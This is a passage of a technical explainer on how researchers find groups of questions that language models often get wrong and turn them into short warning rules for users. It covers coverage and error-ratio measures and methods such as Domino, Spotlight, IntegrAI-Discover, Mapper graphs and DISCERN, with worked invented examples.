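# Finding Where Language Models Err and Stating It as Rules for Users

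## What an error rule is and how one is made

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, get some kinds of question wrong far more often than others, and it is hard for users to guess which kinds. Someone who has seen a model write a poem or untangle an intricate question will tend to assume that it can also do simple arithmetic. That inference is much less safe for a language model than for a person, and people end up relying on answers they should have worked out or looked up themselves. An error rule is a short written warning that describes a kind of question and advises the user not to rely on the model for it. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make such rules automatically. They search a model's test results for groups of questions it often gets wrong, describe each group in a sentence, and teach the sentences to users.

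*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of an error rule for a large language model (LLM): "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable", such as 3x + 5 = 20. The paper divides making and testing such a rule into four stages: split a set of questions by whether the model answered correctly, find and describe the patterns among its failures, teach people those patterns, and measure whether the teaching helped.

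### One rule through four stages

The first stage needs a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. Researchers run one model on the benchmark and separate the questions the model got right from those it got wrong. Two benchmarks matter most here. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects ranging from anatomy and marketing to moral scenarios. One question from the health subjects asks which of four structures, including sweat glands and motor neurons, derives from a tissue called ectomesenchyme. The other benchmark, from *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024), has 4,900 computer-generated problems tied to the American school curriculum from kindergarten to eighth grade. In one problem, a truck driver starts with 9 gallons of fuel, adds 21/36 of a gallon at one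 station and 26/42 at the next, and the model must give the total.

Errors on such collections cluster. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, on MMLU. The model got 69% of the questions right overall, but 86% in psychology and sociology and 43% in machine learning.

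The second stage is to find these bunches and describe them in words. Sometimes people have already sorted the questions into categories, called meta-labels. Every MMLU question is labeled with its subject, and every MathCAMPS problem with its curriculum standard. Where meta-labels exist, finding the weak spots only requires counting the errors under each one. The specimen rule is an easy case because "Solve linear equations in one variable" is itself an eighth-grade curriculum standard.

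Requests typed into a chat window carry no such labels, so an automatic method has to form the groups itself. It usually turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Two questions about adding fractions get lists much closer to each other than to the list for a question about the kidney. A clustering algorithm then groups questions whose embeddings are close together. A group is an error region (many papers call it an error slice) if the model errs on it more often than it does overall. A language model reads examples from the region and writes a short description of what they have in common, which is called the failure pattern.

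A region and its description can cover different questions, because each determines in its own way whether a question fits the pattern. Mozannar and colleagues define a region by a centre, a radius and a set of weights on the numbers in the embedding. A question belongs if its weighted distance from the centre is smaller than the radius. The user never sees that distance, so she must decide whether her question fits by reading the sentence that describes the region. If the sentence describes it badly, she will apply the warning to some questions outside the region and miss some inside it.

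The third stage turns the pattern into a rule by adding advice ("do not use the LLM for ..."), and users learn the rule in a training session before they start work with the model. Researchers call this training onboarding, a term borrowed from the induction of new employees. Users can also learn when to rely on the model. Mozannar and colleagues advised them to do so for a region of marketing questions where the model scored 92% and people scored 40%.

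The fourth stage is a user study, and its result depends on what the researchers measure. They can measure team accuracy, which is the share of final answers that are right when a person answers with the model's help. They can also measure error anticipation, which is how well a person predicts from the question alone whether the model will get it wrong. On MMLU, teaching clearly improved error anticipation but showed no benefit for team accuracy.

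All four stages concern one particular model, and a rule that holds for one model can be false for another. The example rule, which Stringham and colleagues offer to illustrate the form of a rule and not as a finding, is false for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the school benchmark, it got 92% right over all grades but 64% on the eighth-grade part, which covers equations in one variable, square and cube roots, and pairs of simultaneous equations. Stringham and colleagues record an accuracy of 0% on the simultaneous equations. If the three kinds of problem are equally numerous, as 4,900 problems over 49 standards would suggest, that zero alone limits the eighth-grade score to 67%, and GPT-4o must have solved about 96% of the other problems. Users who followed the rule would have given up good answers for no benefit. The rule is sound for CodeLlama 7B, a small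 model from Meta that got 16% of the eighth-grade problems right. Even if all its right answers had been to equations in one variable, it would have solved fewer than half of those equations.

### Coverage and error ratio

Which patterns deserve a user's attention? Stringham and colleagues propose two measures. Let W be the set of questions the model got wrong, R the set it got right, and G the set of questions that match a pattern. Then

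$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|} \qquad\qquad \text{error ratio}(G) = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap R|}$$

Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers within the pattern. It is easy to mistake for the error rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers. An error ratio of r corresponds to an error rate of r/(1 + r), so a ratio of 0.5 means one answer in three is wrong.

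An invented example shows the difference between the two. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The pattern "linear equations in one variable" matches 90 of the questions, and the model gets 40 of those wrong and 50 right. Coverage is 40/200, or 20%. The error ratio is 40/50, or 0.8, and the error rate is 40/90, or 44%. So 9% of the questions account for 20% of the errors, and the model errs on them a little over twice as often as it does overall. The table compares this pattern with others, also invented.

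| Pattern | Questions matched | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations about pirate ships | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.5% | 3.0 | 75% |
| Linear equations in one variable | 90 | 40 | 50 | 20% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Complex problem solving | 700 | 160 | 540 | 80% | 0.30 | 23% |
| Any question at all | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 100% | 0.25 | 20% |

Coverage rises down the table, but usefulness does not. A pattern that matches every question covers every error, and its error rate is the model's overall error rate. "Complex problem solving", which Stringham and colleagues use as their example of a pattern too broad to act on, is hardly better. A user who followed it would avoid the model on 700 questions and lose 540 right answers to avoid 160 wrong ones. Automatic methods do produce descriptions like this. One of the regions that Mozannar and colleagues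 found in MMLU was described as various questions on topics such as algebra, biology, public relations and statistics "with multiple options to choose from", but every MMLU question has multiple options.

The pirate ship example fails for the opposite reason. The error rate is high, but hardly anyone will come across such a question, and three errors out of four could easily be bad luck. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes the same tension for tables of data about people. A model may not do much worse on all the Germans in a table than on everyone else, because the group is too large. German men aged 30 may show a high error but be too few to affect the model's overall performance.

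The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on the use. In their own analysis, Stringham and colleagues treat a pattern as worth teaching once its ratio reaches 0.5, but they allow that in medical diagnosis a ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, may justify a warning. They also expect that models that rarely err will need lower thresholds. When a model gets everything wrong, the ratio has no finite value because there are no right answers to divide by. This happened with the standard on simultaneous equations. A warning there would have been the easiest to justify, but they left the standard out so that it would not skew the analysis.

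Neither measure accounts for how well the user would do without the model. In the invented example, someone who follows the rule on linear equations avoids 40 wrong answers but gives up 50 right ones. She benefits only if she can get more than 50 of the 90 right by other means. Mozannar and colleagues include this comparison in the search itself. For each question, they compare the person's answer with the model's, and they look for regions where users' existing habits of reliance lead them to the worse of the two. If the model does badly in a region but people do even worse, this method would advise using the model, while a rule based on the model's errors alone could advise against it.

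### From tables of data to chat assistants

The search for groups of errors is older than chat assistants. Chung and colleagues worked with tables, where each example is a row with named columns. In their opening case, a program predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, was 0.35 over everyone and 0.56 for people with doctorates. Such a group, or slice, needs no further description because it is already defined by "education = doctorate". Images have no columns, so Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, searched in embeddings that place images and text in one space. Theirs was the first method of this kind to describe its slices in words, and it identified 36% of the slices in 1,235 test settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The errors could be serious. Programs trained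 to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often erred on patients who had none. *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022) set out a framework for finding and explaining error slices in language tasks, and Mozannar and colleagues (2023) combined finding slices, describing them and training users in one pipeline. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms, one example at a time, what belongs to a slice while the search is running. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, groups test questions by which models pass them and which fail, and one of his trials used 18 models and 2,664 single-turn tasks.

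### What the question is about and how the answer fails

Some of the newest work describes answers rather than questions. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model read wrong answers and label the first major mistake in each. The failures of 83 models on 35 datasets yielded 17 categories, including "Computation Error", "Missing Required Element" and "Unit Conversion Error". Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that a wrong answer to a question on differential equations may come from a misread question, a miscalculation or a wrong axiom, and that counting failures by topic cannot distinguish these causes. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object on similar grounds to embeddings computed from the question alone, which tend to cluster by topic and so mix different mechanisms of error. They have a language model describe what went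 wrong, then embed that description together with the question.

This is probably the better kind of description for a developer who wants to repair a model. A user who is deciding whether to ask the model a question has no answer to examine yet. She can easily see whether her question is a linear equation in one variable, but she cannot tell from the question whether the model will make an arithmetic slip. Knowing that slips are common may help her check the answer afterwards, but it does not help her decide when to avoid using the model.

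GPT-4o's failures on simultaneous equations can be described by topic or by mechanism. The topic is pairs of simultaneous equations. The mechanism, as Mishra and colleagues observed, is that the model relies too heavily on decimal approximations when it should be working with fractions. The mechanism explains more and might suggest a remedy, such as asking for exact fractions, but only the topic lets a user recognise the danger before she has seen any working.

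Some error types translate into properties of questions. "Unit Conversion Error" suggests a warning about questions that require converting units, while "Missing Required Element" suggests nothing so definite. Even when the translation is easy, finding the error ratio requires a new count that includes the right answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sort only the wrong answers, so their categories show each type's share of the errors but not how often the model converts units correctly. A model could make most of its mistakes in unit conversion and still get nineteen out of twenty conversions right, in which case a rule against asking for them would do more harm than good.

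## Finding groups of questions a model gets wrong

An embedding turns each question into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the model gets more questions wrong in some regions of that space than in others. The methods in this section differ in how they draw boundaries around these regions and in how they decide which regions to select.

### Clustering the errors

The simplest approach is to sort only the questions the model got wrong into clusters. With k-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, the researcher first chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

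*SEAL* (2022) is an interactive tool for examining the errors of text classifiers. It keeps the 2% of examples with the highest loss and clusters them with a variant of K-means. It sets the number of clusters by a rule of thumb, the square root of n/2, where n is the number of examples being clustered. For a test set of 20,000 examples, it would keep 400 and sort them into about 14 clusters, whatever kinds of mistakes the model had made.

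Clustering only the errors has a more serious drawback because it ignores the right answers, as does sorting wrong answers by type. Suppose a model gets 50 of 500 algebra questions wrong and 20 of 40 probability questions. Algebra will produce the bigger cluster, even though the model gets only 10% of the algebra questions wrong, compared with 50% of the probability questions.

### Domino and Spotlight

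Two methods from 2021 and 2022, developed mainly on image classifiers, use the right answers from the start. Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, replaces K-means with a mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds and gives each example a probability of belonging to each cloud. In an ordinary mixture model, a cloud has only a size, a position and a shape. In Domino it also has a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. If an example has embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, its fit to cloud j is

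$$P(S_j)\; P(z \mid S_j)\; P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The algorithm adjusts all the clouds until they fit the examples as well as possible overall. The number γ sets how much similar mistakes count relative to similar content. At γ = 0, Domino ignores the labels and predictions and groups images only by what they show. With a larger γ, it groups pictures of empty sky that the classifier mistook for pictures of birds, even if the skies look rather different.

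Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this by planting weaknesses in classifiers, for instance by making one kind of image rare in the training data. When the weakness came from rare or mislabelled images, about 64% of the ten highest-ranked images in a Domino slice belonged to the planted group, roughly twice the figure for the next best method. When the classifier had learned a misleading association, Domino did worse than a baseline that only sorted images by correct label and predicted label.

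Much of this may not carry over to multiple-choice questions. When a classifier predicts a bird where there is none, the labels describe the kind of mistake, but when a model chooses B instead of C, they don't, because the letters have no meaning of their own. Free-form answers don't even have a fixed list of labels. The part of Domino that improves on ordinary clustering therefore has little useful information in either case.

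Spotlight, the slightly earlier method of d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, does not divide up the whole space. It looks for one area where the loss is high. Each example gets a weight that depends on its distance from a centre μ:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\,\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

An example at the centre has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 with distance, faster if τ is large. The algorithm searches for the μ and τ that give the highest weighted average loss while keeping the total weight at or above a minimum size S. Without that minimum, it would narrow to the single worst example. The search starts with an area that covers the entire dataset and shrinks it over 5,000 steps. To find a second area, the algorithm reduces the loss of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

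Spotlight has an advantage over dividing the space into clusters, which tends to split a high-loss area between several clusters. d'Eon and colleagues compared it with an ordinary mixture model on four datasets, and on three of them the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster. On the fourth, Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher loss than the first spotlight but covered fewer reviews. The first spotlight on that dataset picked out reviews written in Spanish, which a classifier trained on English consistently classified as negative. A list of the worst individual errors would have missed this pattern because almost all of them were reviews with the wrong star rating.

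Results were less encouraging in the test most relevant to error rules, which used SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles. The algorithm's spotlights picked out questions on packet switching and civil disobedience, the two article categories with the highest loss, without access to the category names. But d'Eon and colleagues found little structure beyond the categories, so counting errors under the existing labels would have worked as well. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that researchers tried Spotlight, Domino and similar methods mainly on image classification and on a few constrained language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

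Spotlight also uses embeddings from the final layer of the model under test, which companies that sell access to chat assistants do not usually expose. This may not matter much, because on natural images Eyuboglu and colleagues recovered the planted groups better with embeddings from a separate model than with those from the classifier's own final layer, by nearly 15 percentage points.

### IntegrAI-Discover

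Mozannar and colleagues built their search algorithm, IntegrAI-Discover, on Spotlight. Domino and Spotlight use only the model's errors, while IntegrAI-Discover also uses the users' own answers and habits. A companion algorithm, IntegrAI-Describe, describes the resulting regions in words.

For each question, the algorithm needs the correct answer, the model's answer, the answer a person gave unaided, and a record of whether a person who could see the model's answer relied on it. Collecting these takes two studies. In one, people answer alone. In the other, they see the model's answer next to a "Use AI" button, and pressing the button counts as reliance. The model must not have been trained on the questions, or it would look more accurate than it is.

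**The region.** Write c for a region's centre, γ for its radius (unrelated to the γ in Domino) and w for its scaling vector, the list of weights on the numbers in the embedding. A question with embedding e belongs to the region if

$$\lVert w \circ (e - c)\rVert < \gamma$$

where ∘ means multiplying number by number. (The full version appends the model's answer to the embedding, so that a region can depend on what the model said as well as on what the user asked.) Spotlight's beam is equally wide in every direction, whereas the weights let this region be narrow in some directions and long in others. Take a space of two dimensions, with the centre at (0, 0), a radius of 1 and weights of 2 and 0.5. A question at (0.4, 1.0) has a weighted distance of 0.94 and belongs to the region. A question at (0.6, 0) has a weighted distance of 1.2 and does not, although it lies closer to the centre.

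Each region comes with one piece of advice, either "use the model" or "ignore the model". A region's gain is the number of mistakes people make in it now, minus the number they would make if they followed the advice. The table gives two invented regions of 100 questions each. In the first, people take the model's answer on 60 questions, and it is wrong on 36 of them. They answer the other 40 themselves and get 12 wrong, for a total of 48 mistakes.

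| | Fractions | Anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 58 | 45 |
| Person wrong when answering alone | 30 | 70 |
| Mistakes under present habits | 48 | 57 |
| Gain from "ignore the model" | 18 | −13 |
| Gain from "use the model" | −10 | 12 |

The algorithm would advise people to ignore the model on fractions and to use it on anatomy, even though the model's error ratio on anatomy is 45/55, or 0.82.

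Each region must contain between a minimum and a maximum share of all the questions, and its gain must reach a set minimum. Its advice must be the better choice for at least a set fraction of the questions in it. Mozannar and colleagues also want every region to have a theme that a person could state briefly, but the algorithm doesn't check for one. They rely on the embedding to place questions with a common theme close together.

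The condition on agreement can make the algorithm reject a region whose advice would prevent mistakes. The paper counts a question towards "use the model" only if the model is right and the person is wrong. Every other question counts towards "ignore", including those that both get right or both get wrong. Suppose the model is right and the person wrong on 12 of the fraction questions and 40 of the anatomy questions. Then the advice to ignore the model matches 88% of the fraction questions, but the advice to use it matches only 40% of the anatomy questions. If the condition requires 80% agreement, the algorithm rejects the anatomy region, even though its advice would prevent 12 mistakes.

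**The search.** An optimiser improves a region by nudging its centre, radius and weights in whatever direction raises the gain. With a sharp boundary, most small nudges carry no question across it, so the gain stays the same and the optimiser cannot tell which way to go. Mozannar and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test of membership with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs smoothly from 0 to 1. If d is a question's weighted distance from the centre, its degree of membership is

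$$\sigma\big(20(\gamma - d)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A question on the boundary counts as half a member. One 0.1 inside counts as 0.88 of a member and one 0.1 outside as 0.12, so any small change to the region changes the total slightly. The limits on size and agreement become penalties, and a region that breaks one loses points in proportion to how far it is past the limit.

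The algorithm is greedy: it adds regions one at a time and never adjusts earlier ones. To find each region, it takes 20 typical questions as possible centres, optimises briefly from each, and then optimises for longer from the most promising. It does this once for "use the model" and once for "ignore the model", and keeps the region with the larger gain if that gain is large enough. It then assumes that people follow the new advice, so when it scores the next region it counts only the mistakes that remain. A question that falls in several regions gets the advice of the majority, and outside all the regions people keep their old habits.

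Stringham and colleagues ran the same algorithm without any human data. They replaced users' real habits with the assumption that the model does well enough on every question, so a region produces a gain only where that assumption fails. They allowed regions containing 3% to 20% of the questions and required at least a third of the answers in each region to be wrong, which corresponds to their error ratio of 0.5. This is a practical way to look for failure patterns, but it omits the comparison with people that distinguishes IntegrAI-Discover from the older methods.

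### Results on MMLU

Mozannar and colleagues tested the search on MMLU before teaching its regions to people. They used Flan-T5-XL, a small open model from Google, and a simulated human. Each method could find up to ten regions on 70% of the questions, and the researchers then measured the error rate of the simulated team following the advice on the other 30%. They also tested whether the methods could recover regions that the researchers had planted.

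| Method | Team error on new questions | Match with planted regions (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI-Discover | 45.3% | 0.17 |
| K-means | 45.3% | 0.09 |
| Domino | 48.1% | 0.11 |

The elaborate search therefore did no better than K-means on team error. It also did no better on the other text dataset, where the task was to judge the sentiment of sentences. IntegrAI-Discover had an error of 20.2% there, against 20.0% for both K-means and Domino. It did better on blurred photographs of roads, where the task was to spot traffic lights, with an error of 17.8% against 19.0% for K-means and 18.9% for Domino.

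However, the MMLU test was not a fair trial of the algorithm's main idea. The simulated person answered a random half of the questions correctly and had random habits of reliance, so there was no subject in which this person was especially weak or trusted the model too much. Any method could find only where Flan-T5-XL's accuracy was above or below 50%, and K-means was sufficient for that. We can't tell from this test whether real data on people's answers and habits would have given IntegrAI-Discover an advantage on MMLU.

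For the second test, Mozannar and colleagues simulated both the model and the person. Each was 95% accurate in some MMLU subjects, 60% accurate in others, and 75% accurate in the rest. They used the adjusted Rand index to compare the regions a method finds with those built into the simulation. The index measures how often the two groupings agree on whether a pair of questions belongs together, corrected for chance agreement. A perfect match scores 1, and a random grouping scores about 0.

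IntegrAI-Discover did best, but its score of 0.17 is much nearer to chance than to a match. The planted regions were also about as easy to find as such regions get, because each was a school or university subject and questions on one subject tend to share vocabulary. A weakness that cuts across subjects would probably be harder to find. The method may well find some places where a rule would help, but these results give little reason to trust the boundaries it draws around them.

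### Mapper graphs

Stringham and colleagues also tried Mapper graphs, which link many small clusters into a larger structure. The method comes from topological data analysis, the study of the shape of a cloud of data points. They measured the length of each question's embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and divided the range of lengths into 100 intervals, each overlapping the next by half. Within each interval they ran DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense patches of points and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Each cluster becomes a node of the graph. Because the intervals overlap, a question can belong to two nodes, and an edge joins nodes that share questions.

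The next step is to merge neighbouring nodes that contain errors. Each node has a score, its coverage multiplied by its error ratio, and two connected nodes merge if the merged node scores higher. If a group has w wrong answers and r right ones, and the model made W errors in all, the score is

$$\frac{w}{W}\cdot\frac{w}{r} = \frac{w^2}{W r}$$

Suppose the model made 200 errors, and one node has 10 wrong answers and 10 right, for a score of 0.05. Merging it with a neighbour would give a group with 16 wrong and 20 right, which scores 0.064, so the method merges them. Adding a third node would bring the totals to 21 wrong and 60 right and lower the score to 0.037, so the method leaves that node out. When no merger raises the score, the method returns the highest-scoring groups, up to the number the researcher asked for.

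The product is meant to balance coverage against error ratio, but it tends to favour broad patterns. Among the invented patterns in the previous section, the useless "any question at all" would score 1 × 0.25, or 0.25, while "linear equations in one variable" would score only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

Merging one neighbour at a time limits this but does not prevent it. Adding a small cluster raises the score whenever the cluster's error ratio is more than about half the group's. A group with a ratio of 0.8 will therefore absorb a small neighbour with a ratio of 0.45, which Stringham and colleagues would not consider worth teaching on its own. Each such addition lowers the group's ratio, so the next neighbour can have a lower ratio and still be added.

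### Asking a person what belongs

In all the methods so far, the algorithm decides which errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* involves a person in the search, and it opens with an example. In 2025, GPT-5 was asked whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered Montreal. The correct answer is London, and the model may have erred because it associates cold cities with the north. An active method would then propose a related question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 answered "South", which is also wrong. A person then confirms that the two errors are of the same kind, and the method uses that judgement to choose its next question.

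The experiments used online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, which people had already tagged with properties such as "female", "christian", "disagree" and "sad". The goal was to train a classifier to identify the comments in a given group using as few tags as possible. The classifier's inputs were internal representations from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The most effective strategies were to request tags for the comments on which the classifier was least certain. With 2% to 10% of the tags, these strategies came close to the accuracy of training on all of them. For the "disagree" group, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy using 250 of the 12,504 tags.

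This saves labour, but the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the group is. If 15% of comments belonged to it, a classifier that put every comment outside the group would be right 85% of the time. Some groups were also much harder to learn than others. A simpler classifier learned to recognise "female" and "christian" from a few hundred tags, but on "disagree" and "sad" it barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Comments about women or Christians tend to share words, while comments that readers disagree with can be about anything. The groups existed before the experiment began, so it tested how well a method can fill in a known group, not whether a person and a program together can discover a new one.

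### Where the search goes wrong

The geography questions illustrate Huang and colleagues' objection to embedding the question alone. If the guess about climate is right, the colder city lies further south in all the questions the model gets wrong. An embedding is unlikely to capture that and would place these questions near others about cities.

Saban clustered 1,253 tasks on which at least one leading model failed, using several methods. Clustering only by the meaning of the text left 45.2% of the tasks outside any cluster, while clustering mainly by which models passed or failed each task left only 3.0% outside. Most clusters from the second method mixed benchmarks, grouping factual questions from MMLU with programming problems, for example. This suggests that the same models can fail on tasks that have little in common on the surface. But the clusters do not directly help a user with a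 new question, because there is no record of which models pass or fail it.

When embeddings do find regions, these are often topics that someone has already labelled. For their user study, Mozannar and colleagues drew questions from 14 MMLU subjects and gave the algorithm each question with its subject name. Ten of the eleven region descriptions they list amount to a subject or a few related subjects, such as marketing, sociology or anatomy. Counting errors by subject would have led to much the same rules, so the study provides little evidence of how well the search would work on unlabelled requests.

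The number and size of the regions are also arbitrary. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights covering between 0.1% and 10% of the data. The smallest showed no common theme and the largest were too mixed, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for everything else. Mozannar and colleagues allowed a region to hold up to half the questions in one test and up to a fifth in the other. In Saban's study, the number of clusters ranged from 8 to 25 depending on how much weight he gave to the text, and repeating his preferred setting gave 23 clusters instead of 25. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) group the errors of image classifiers with a mixture model inspired by Domino, and the number of groups is still a setting to tune. They also rank the groups, partly because some reflect noise more than any systematic weakness.

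The same errors could lead to a warning about mathematics, fractions, or adding fractions with different denominators. The warning a user learns may depend on a numerical setting the researcher chose before looking at any errors.

Finally, IntegrAI-Discover's comparison with people is expensive. For the road photographs, Mozannar and colleagues collected human answers and reliance decisions on 400 images. They trained another program to predict what people would have done on the rest, so most of the "human" data in that search was predicted by a model. In their MMLU study, they paid participants $3 for every 15 questions. At that rate, one answer to each of the benchmark's 14,000 questions would cost $2,800, and a second round with the model's answers on screen would cost the same again. One person's answer is also a poor estimate of how people in general would do. The unaided answers can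 be reused when a new model comes out, but the reliance data can't, because they record how people treated the old model.

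## Putting a group into words

Users can't apply a centre and a radius, or a list of questions, so each region needs a description in words.

### Stored phrases and summaries

Domino picks its descriptions from a list. For everyday photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made the list by adding each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia to "a photo of". For portraits of celebrities, a language model filled the gaps in thirty templates, such as "a photo of a ... woman". Domino embeds images and text in the same space, so it can compare a phrase directly with a group of images. It averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, a slice of bird photographs would probably get the phrase "a photo of bird", which fits every bird in the dataset, including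 those the classifier recognises.

In tests on photographs, the method ranked the planted group's name or a synonym first for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the kind of weakness, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%. That is a good result for a choice among thousands of phrases, but the right answers were short names. The method can only return phrases on its list, and a list made from single words has no phrase for adding fractions with different denominators.

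*SEAL* removes that limit by giving the examples in a cluster to a language model, GPT-3, and asking for a short and precise label. Labels for clusters of more than about 25 examples tended to be generic, such as "restaurant reviews", so the tool splits large clusters until each holds fewer than 25. Smaller clusters get more specific labels, but some of what their examples have in common will be coincidence. The labels for film reviews included "Reviews of movies starring 'Bill'" and "Movies with 'stranger' in title", and it is hard to see why either property would make a review difficult to classify.

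GPT-3's prompt also contained only examples from inside the cluster. A language model given twenty questions about fractions can accurately describe them as "school mathematics questions", but the prompt would include no evidence that the tested model does well on most school mathematics.

### IntegrAI-Describe

Mozannar and colleagues designed IntegrAI-Describe to show the language model what lies outside the region as well. Each example first needs a text, which for a photograph is a caption. The procedure then has four steps:

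1. Pick 15 examples at random from inside the region and 5 from outside. Ask a language model for a short sentence that describes the first set and distinguishes it from the second.
2. Compute the embedding of that sentence. Find the outside example most similar to it and the inside example least similar to it.
3. Add these two examples to the sets and ask for a new sentence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

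Step 2 uses the outside example that the sentence is most likely to include by mistake and the inside example it is most likely to miss.

The paper illustrates this with a region of photographs of highways at night without cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and several kinds of weather. It left out the absence of cars because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The search then found a photograph outside the region, showing a city street at night with many cars, and one inside it, showing a highway on a clear night. With these two added, the next description contrasted a clear highway with busy city streets. One more round produced a "clear and uncongested highway" at night in various weather conditions. This is close, although "uncongested" is looser than "no cars", and a highway full of cars would have been a better counterexample than a city street.

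To measure what each part of the method contributes, Mozannar and colleagues used MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They formed 73 groups, each made up of the photographs that contain a particular kind of object, such as an apple. The methods described each group from its captions, and the score measured how similar the embedding of the description was to that of the object's name. The researchers chose simple groups because standard scores can be misleading for descriptions of complex ones. For the empty highways, for example, SEAL's label "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions" scored higher than IntegrAI's more informative description.

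| Method | Similarity to the object's name |
|---|---|
| Best single caption | 39.8 |
| SEAL | 44.1 |
| IntegrAI-Describe without outside examples | 65.1 |
| With outside examples, first description only | 67.0 |
| With outside examples, 5 more rounds | 66.0 |
| With outside examples, 10 more rounds | 68.0 |

For the apples, the method produced "fruit" without outside examples and "apple" with them. Outside examples are meant to narrow a description in this way, but across all the groups they added only 1 to 3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Extra rounds made no clear difference. The best version beat SEAL by 24 points, and the version without outside examples or extra rounds already beat it by 21. That 21-point lead probably came from the prompt, which included a worked example with the one-word answer "sheep".

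Even the small gain from contrast is uncertain, because the prompt with outside examples also called for more than one word, while the prompt without them called for only one.

A set of photographs that all contain an apple is also far easier to describe than a mixed set of questions that a model gets wrong. Descriptions of real regions were much vaguer. In the user study on road photographs, all ten descriptions began with "depict various". One covered city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs, which must fit a large part of the dataset. Two compared the region with "the outside examples", a phrase that makes sense only to someone who has seen the prompt. Mozannar and colleagues had written these descriptions with an earlier prompt, which they judged slightly worse than the later one. But when Stringham and colleagues rated how well IntegrAI's descriptions of language-model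 errors matched known failure patterns, on a scale from 1 to 5, the best average was only 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out key aspects of the pattern.

### DISCERN

IntegrAI-Describe stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the sentence fits the region. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) adds a check for fit. It describes the errors of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into fixed categories. It clusters the texts by their embeddings and keeps only the error regions, and GPT-3.5 writes a description of each one. A second language model, Mixtral, then judges whether individual texts from inside and outside the cluster fit the description, and GPT-3.5 uses these judgements to revise it. The loop ends when the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside, or after five rounds. Using a different model for the check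 reduces the risk that a model simply approves its own wording.

Some revisions were slight. The first description of one cluster of news stories was about legal and regulatory challenges in the internet and technology sectors. The refined one was about legal and regulatory issues in those sectors that "are debated" in the news. Menon and Srivastava consider the mention of debate more precise, but few readers would sort the stories differently because of it.

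The researchers mainly tested the descriptions indirectly, by having GPT-3.5 write 1,000 new training examples, retraining a small classifier with them, and measuring its accuracy.

| Source of the new examples | Types of question | News topics | COVID tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before retraining) | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Texts from the cluster, no description | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
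| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Refined description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Refinement clearly helped only on news topics. The other differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Refinement seems to have mattered more within the weak clusters. On the COVID tweets, their median error rate was 41% after training from the first descriptions and 28% after training from the refined ones. But when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the first version did better than the refined one on question types (81.1% against 79.6%), and the two were nearly equal on news topics. Refinement may therefore help little when a stronger model writes the descriptions.

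Menon and Srivastava also tested whether people could apply the descriptions. Twenty-four participants saw either a description of a cluster or examples from it, then judged whether new texts belonged. The texts from outside the cluster were chosen to resemble those inside it. Participants were right 79.2% of the time with descriptions and 62.5% with examples. This is some evidence that a description works better than a set of examples, but the study was small. The only result the paper reports as even marginally significant is how helpful participants found the descriptions. The study did not compare refined descriptions with first drafts.

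### When the sentence is wider than the region

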